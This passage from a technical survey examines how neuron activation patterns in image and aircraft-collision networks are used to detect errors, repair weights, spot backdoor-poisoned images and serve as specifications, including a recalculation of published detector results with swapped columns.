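The published results for DeepInfer and *Prophecy* can't be right, apparently because the TP and FP columns are swapped. For DeepInfer on CIFAR10, the study lists 3,938 correctly detected errors, but the network made only 1,955 errors on the test images. With the columns exchanged, all 30 rows for each tool match the numbers of right and wrong answers that the study lists for each network. SelfChecker's CIFAR10 row is consistent as published. The table shows the CIFAR10 results with the columns exchanged for DeepInfer and *Prophecy*.

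| Tool | Errors flagged, of 1,955 | Correct answers flagged, of 8,045 | Share of alarms that are justified | MCC as published | MCC after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,244 (64%) | 207 (3%) | 86% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer | 1,492 (76%) | 3,938 (49%) | 27% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| *Prophecy* | 186 (10%) | 91 (1%) | 67% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| *Prophecy*, balanced training data | 1,423 (73%) | 1,511 (19%) | 49% | 0.50 | 0.47 |

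Pinconschi and colleagues conclude that DeepInfer and SelfChecker perform equally well on images. After the exchange, SelfChecker is clearly the best of the three, while DeepInfer flags half of the correct answers.

*Prophecy* flagged few images in its standard configuration. Pinconschi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the network made too few errors for the trees to learn from. The same shortage limited the mined rules for misclassified digits and for CLIP. Balancing correct and incorrect examples in the training data raised the detection rate from 10% to 73%, but led to false alarms on almost a fifth of the correct answers.

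The exchange changes the results for tabular data even more. The published average MCC is 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for *Prophecy*. With the columns exchanged, *Prophecy*'s average falls to 0.21 and DeepInfer's to −0.05, which is no better than guessing. An exchange can't correct SelfChecker's average, because its rows are based on 538 errors for each of the twelve bank networks, although ten of them made only 189 to 212. The study's finding that DeepInfer performs best on average therefore doesn't hold, and its figures don't allow a full ranking for tabular data.

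*Prophecy* is much faster than SelfChecker and uses much less memory. On CIFAR10, *Prophecy* needed 2 minutes and about 4 gigabytes of memory to prepare its trees, while SelfChecker needed 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes. Checking the test images took *Prophecy* 26 seconds and SelfChecker almost 23 minutes.

Pinconschi and colleagues report a single run of each tool, and *Prophecy*'s results varied between runs until they fixed its random seed. They also left out the simplest alternative, flagging answers to which the network assigns a low probability, because earlier work had found such probabilities unreliable. So the study can't show whether mined patterns detect more errors than these probabilities do.

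### Repairing a network

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses patterns to correct the weights of a trained network. Repairing a hidden layer requires a target for its neurons, but the training labels specify only the final answer. *NNrepair* therefore uses the pattern with the highest support for the correct class as the target. It compares a misclassified image with this pattern and marks every neuron whose state differs as suspicious. It then selects the incoming weights that contribute more to such a neuron on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, and uses a solver to find small changes that put the neurons into the required states without disturbing correct examples. In the paper's small example, changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches one neuron off and corrects the answer. The method makes a separate repair for each class and combines the results.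 On MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, accuracy rose by up to 45.56 percentage points on poisoned images, 10.40 points on adversarial images and 0.20 points on ordinary ones. These figures don't isolate the value of patterns, because *NNrepair* can also repair the last layer, where it uses the correct labels as the target instead of a pattern.

### Detecting poisoned inputs

*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses patterns to defend against backdoor attacks. In these attacks, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training images so that the network later assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. The network still works normally on clean images, so most of the errors in a test set that contains some poisoned images come from the trigger. *AntidoteRT* mines threshold patterns for these errors in the last hidden layer and treats any new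 image that follows one as poisoned. To remove the trigger, it averages heat maps over the images that follow the same pattern, subtracts the average for correctly classified images, and blacks out the pixels that stand out before it classifies the image again. Usman and colleagues tested the method on networks for digits, photographs and traffic signs, in which the attacks succeeded on 94% to almost 100% of poisoned images. They report that it detected and corrected poisoned images better than two earlier defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. The method needs some poisoned images with known correct labels, so it can't be expected to recognise a trigger that is missing from the test set.

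## Whether a pattern can serve as a specification

A specification is a precise statement of what a system is supposed to do. Engineers can often write one before the system exists and then use it to judge every version they build. This is rarely possible for image recognition, because nobody knows how to define a handwritten 1 in terms of pixel values. An alternative is to take the definition from the trained network, in the form of a proved activation pattern. Whether this works depends on what people need from a specification, which may be an independent standard of correctness, coverage of the inputs that matter, a meaning that stays the same when the network changes, or terms they can understand and assess.

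### The case for patterns

Geng and colleagues use the term "data as specification" for the standard approach, which relies on L∞ balls around labelled images. They consider it overfitted because it doesn't cover new images of the same class. Their alternative, "neural representation as specification", uses the pattern that most images of a class share. They proved the pattern for the digit 1 over the whole input space, then described it as, to some extent, a "reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST".

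In their later work on minimal patterns, Geng and colleagues argue that people use machine learning for tasks they can't define precisely, but verifying the resulting network requires a precise definition. They propose learning the specification as well, with a separate algorithm. On this view, an L∞ ball is also a learned specification, produced by a crude algorithm that takes the neighbourhood of one data point.

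The later work also sets a stricter condition, that a pattern can count as a definition of a class if it ideally covers all data from that class. The proved pattern for the digit 1 falls short, since 176 of the 1,135 test images of ones don't follow it.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

The solver proves that the network assigns any data covered by a verified pattern to the corresponding class. This is weaker than Geng and colleagues' claim that the data provably belongs to that class.

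Suppose the toy network classifies every input correctly, and someone then swaps its two output formulas, so that y₁ = b₂ − b₁ and y₂ = b₁ − b₂. The altered network gives the wrong class for every input that isn't a tie. The pattern {b₁ on} now implies class 2, and the proof is as short as before. The query doesn't include the correct answer, so we can't tell from the proof which network is right.

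Labels can still provide a partial check when researchers mine the pattern. Geng and colleagues start from images that people labelled as ones and prove that the network predicts 1. The proof would fail for the altered toy network, because the inputs that people assign to class 1 share a pattern that implies class 2. But the labels provide this check only at the training images, and elsewhere the network's weights determine which inputs follow the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues' decision trees can use the network's own predictions as labels, which removes the check entirely.

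Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that, according to its caption, follows the verified pattern for 1. They attribute the mismatch to an incorrect label. An appendix shows 28 test images for which the network predicts a digit other than the label, and all of them follow the pattern for the predicted digit. Geng and colleagues argue that these images look like the predicted digit to people too, so it is more reasonable to call the labels wrong.

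The image may not follow the proved pattern. By the paper's counts, no images of other digits follow that pattern. Eight images of other digits follow the wider pattern for δ = 1, and the appendix includes an image labeled 7 that follows it. If this is the same image, the caption is wrong about the pattern, since Marabou found counterexamples to the rule for δ = 1.

The objection holds regardless of this detail. If an image follows the proved pattern, the network will classify it as a 1 whether its writer meant a 1 or a 7. Geng and colleagues may well be right about the label, but they defend the network's answer by appealing to how the image looks to people, so human judgement is still the standard of correctness. If the pattern defined the digit, the image would be a 1 by definition, and its appearance would not need to be checked.

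They also suggest that, without such noisy images, all inputs with the same label follow the same pattern, but their counts don't support this. At δ = 0.99, 2,185 of the 10,000 test images don't follow the pattern for their own digit. The 28 examples illustrate a different problem, since they are images that follow the pattern for another digit.

Treating a pattern as a standard of correctness can also hide errors. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath and colleagues list testing as one use of the tool, with rules supplying the "ground truth" for unlabelled data. If a network makes the same mistake throughout a region, a rule about that region will produce labels with the same mistake, and the network will pass the test.

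### Aircraft rules that experts confirmed

People can provide an independent judgement if the rule is in terms that they understand. The ACAS Xu boxes that Gopinath and colleagues computed in 2019 meet this condition. Some came from the 3,600 proved closed patterns, and others from patterns with high support that the solver had failed to prove within 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues report that the boxes revealed new properties of the network, which experts on the system validated. Their examples don't all have the same status:

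| Example | Advisory | Proof of the pattern | Expert confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 31,900 to 37,976 feet away at a bearing of 1.68 to 2.51 radians, relative heading −2.83, drone at 414 to 507 feet per second, intruder at 300 | Clear of conflict | Not stated | Yes |
| Intruder 499 feet away at a bearing of −3.14 to −0.314 radians, relative heading −3.14 to 0, drone at 100 to 571 feet per second, intruder at 0 to 150 | Strong left | Apparently none | Yes |
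| Both speeds irrelevant at 48,608 feet, bearing −3.14, relative heading −2.83 | Clear of conflict | None reported | Yes |
| 20 boxes in an appendix | Clear of conflict | Proved | Not stated for individual boxes |

The paper doesn't give the status of the "strong left" box, but the box must come from an unproved pattern, because all 3,600 proved patterns are for "clear of conflict". A solver could check the box without the pattern, but the paper reports no such check.

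The paper doesn't explain how the experts checked the properties or how many they rejected. It is also unclear whether "valid" means that the network behaves this way or that it should, and only the second would make a property a requirement. The first two boxes are too narrow to serve as requirements as they stand, because one applies only at a distance of exactly 499 feet and the other only at one relative heading and one intruder speed.

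Even so, this is a plausible way to arrive at a specification. If experts decide that a network should behave as a box describes, the box becomes a requirement. The box is defined only in terms of physical quantities, so engineers can also check it on a retrained network without the pattern that suggested it.

### Rules about features that people can name

Boxes over hundreds of pixels are much harder for people to assess. For image networks, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023) used postconditions about features that people can name, such as a shadow on a runway. People first label each image by whether it shows the feature. Tree mining then works as before, with these labels and with thresholds on neuron values as the conditions. In an example from *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), an image shows the digit 1 if one neuron's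 value is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94. Each feature has its own tree, so an image can have several features at once, such as "digit 1" and "contains a straight line".

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method and applied it to two other datasets. Their paper, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks: A Replication Study*, lists the original results alongside the new ones. The figures below are averages over the best rule for each feature, measured on held-out images.

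| Images | Study | Rules | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways | Original | 12 | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Road traffic | Original | 8 | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST digits | Replication | 14 | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma tissue | Replication | 6 | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The runway rules vary widely in accuracy. The rule for a visible centre line has a precision of 93% and a recall of 100%, while the rule for "no skid marks" is wrong for every test image that matches it. The rules come from a dataset of only 450 images.

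The replication's features were easier, so its higher precision doesn't show that the method works better for features in general. For MNIST, the features were single digits or groups of digits, which the network had already learned to tell apart. For the lymphoma images, Formica and colleagues had no labels for the small patches they used, so they took the network's own answers as labels and kept only patches with a score above 95%. Precision on these images therefore measures agreement with the network rather than with a doctor.

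Their results also show how hard it is for one pattern to capture a broader concept. The rules for single digits have an average recall of 72%, but those for the four groups, such as "contains a circle" (0, 6, 8 and 9), reach only 32%.

One limitation of feature rules as specifications is that a solver can't prove them without a mathematical definition of the feature. The statement "this image shows a pedestrian" describes the image, not the network's output, and engineers don't have a formal definition of a pedestrian.

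The rules also infer a property of the input from the pattern, while many requirements need the reverse. Suppose that a network has to report a pedestrian whenever one is present. To use a pattern as the intermediate step, engineers would have to show that every image with a pedestrian follows the pattern, and that every input following the pattern leads to a report. Recall measures how often images with a pedestrian follow the pattern, and for the "pedestrian present" rule it is only 35%. The rule's precision, 70%, measures how often images that follow the pattern show a pedestrian. Even if a solver proved that every input following the pattern leads to a report, the argument would cover only about a third of the test images with pedestrians.

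### Inputs that follow no pattern

A proved rule guarantees nothing about inputs outside its region. Geng and colleagues show this with their six-neuron network from an earlier section, which sorts points in a plane into two classes. In part of the plane, which they call the unspecified region, inputs follow neither class's pattern. The network still classifies these inputs, but without any guarantee.

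Partial specifications are common in ordinary software. A square-root function may be specified only for numbers that aren't negative, and the calling program can check the sign first. A system usually has to run the network on an image to find out whether the image follows a pattern, but the check then takes little extra computation because the network has already computed the neuron states. The system could accept answers for inputs that follow a proved pattern and pass the others to a person. This matches another use that Geng and colleagues suggest for verified patterns, as certificates for individual predictions.

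Wider patterns leave fewer inputs without a guarantee. The toy pattern {b₁ on} covers all of class 1, but only because it means little more than that the network predicts class 1, so checking whether such a pattern correctly defines class 1 is the same task as checking whether the network is correct.

### Patterns after a change to the network

An activation pattern refers to particular neurons, so its meaning can change even if the network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose that an engineer swaps a₁ and a₂ in the toy network, together with all their weights:

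- a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- b₁ = max(0, 0.5a₂ − 0.2a₁) and b₂ = max(0, −0.5a₂ + 0.1a₁)

The scores are the same as before for every input. For example, the input (1, −1) now gives a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2, but b₁ is still 1 and b₂ is still 0. But the old pattern {a₁ on, a₂ off} now requires x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. These conditions describe the quarter of the plane around (0, 1), where class 2 always wins. A rule proved for class 1 is now false for every input that follows its pattern.

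An engineer who knows about the swap can correct the pattern by exchanging the two names. The pattern {b₁ on} doesn't need correcting, because the swap affects only the layer before it. But retraining the network from new random weights leaves no record of which new neuron corresponds to which old one, and an exact counterpart may not exist. Reordering alone gives a layer of 256 neurons about 10⁵⁰⁷ equivalent arrangements.

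Threshold patterns can also fail when the neurons stay in place. Suppose an engineer doubles the weights leading into b₁ and halves those leading out of it. The scores don't change, and b₁ is on for the same inputs, but its value is now twice as large. The pattern "b₁ is at least 0.5" used to guarantee that class 1 wins by at least 1 point, but now guarantees only half a point.

Pruning, which removes neurons or weights to make a network smaller, can change which inputs follow a pattern. If it removes a neuron that the pattern requires to be on, no input can follow the pattern, so the rule is true but applies to no inputs. If the pattern requires that neuron to be off, every input now meets that requirement, so the pattern covers more inputs and the rule may become false.

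A requirement over an L∞ ball also needs a new proof whenever the weights change, but the requirement itself stays the same because it refers only to pixels and a class. A pattern could have this advantage if engineers kept the old network as a reference and required the new network to predict 1 for every input that follows the pattern in the old one. A solver would then have to handle two networks in one query. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the version of VNN-LIB available at the time could refer to only one network.

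How well patterns survive retraining, fine-tuning or pruning is an empirical question, and neither Gopinath and colleagues in 2019 nor Geng and colleagues in 2023 tested their patterns on a changed network. Some indirect evidence comes from Formica and colleagues, who found that the choice of network and training data had a negligible effect on the precision of feature rules but a significant effect on their recall. Because they mined new rules each time, their results suggest that mining can be repeated after a change with similar precision, but they don't show whether the old rules would still hold.

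### The comparison with L∞ balls

Supporters of patterns can reply that L∞ balls, the standard alternative, have similar weaknesses. The balls also depend on data, and they covered less than patterns did in the earlier "weak left" example.

The dependence on data is hard to avoid. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that most attempts to specify a network's correctness rely on the data manifold, meaning the inputs that the network will encounter. For images, nobody has a formula for this set. Geng and colleagues point out that it is also hard to define when two inputs are similar. For example, a cropped image may look much like the original to a person but be far from it in L∞ distance.

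But a ball is defined independently of the network. Its centre and label come from data, and an engineer chooses its radius. People can judge whether changing each pixel by up to a twentieth of the full range could turn a 1 into another digit, without knowing anything about the network. If the label is right and such changes can't change the digit, a proof for the ball shows that the network's answers there are correct. A proof for a pattern covers many more inputs but doesn't support the same conclusion, because the network itself determines which inputs follow the pattern. Someone would have to find out what else the region contains, including images that don't look like digits at all, to judge whether all of its inputs should count as ones.

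### Supporting steps and likely invariants

Many of these objections don't apply if a pattern is only a step in proving another specification. In the ACAS Xu proofs of the previous section, the requirement specified the inputs and the advisory, and the pattern only connected the two. After retraining the network, engineers could keep the requirement and mine a new pattern for the proof.

This works for aircraft because people can state the requirements as ranges of physical quantities. The same approach doesn't solve the problem Geng and colleagues started from, because people have no comparable way to describe all images of the digit 1. Patterns are therefore easier to justify where a written specification already exists than where they would have to replace one.

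Patterns can also be useful without being requirements. Gopinath and colleagues relate their method to earlier work on ordinary programs, including Daikon, a tool that detects likely invariants. Daikon runs a program many times, records the values of its variables, and reports relationships that held in every run, such as "this number is never negative". These invariants describe what the program did, including any bugs. Programmers can still use them to document code, notice unintended changes, or find properties to try to prove. Programmers decide which invariants the program should satisfy. In 2025 Gopinath and colleagues similarly described their own rules as "likely specifications of the model".

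The comparison supports this more modest claim, but mined patterns are harder to use than program invariants. Programmers choose variables for a purpose and usually give them meaningful names, so they can often tell quickly whether an invariant makes sense. They can't interpret a condition on neuron 31 until someone has worked out what that neuron responds to. Invariants are also easy to compare between versions of a program because variables tend to keep their names and roles when the code changes, whereas neurons may not keep their roles when a network is retrained.
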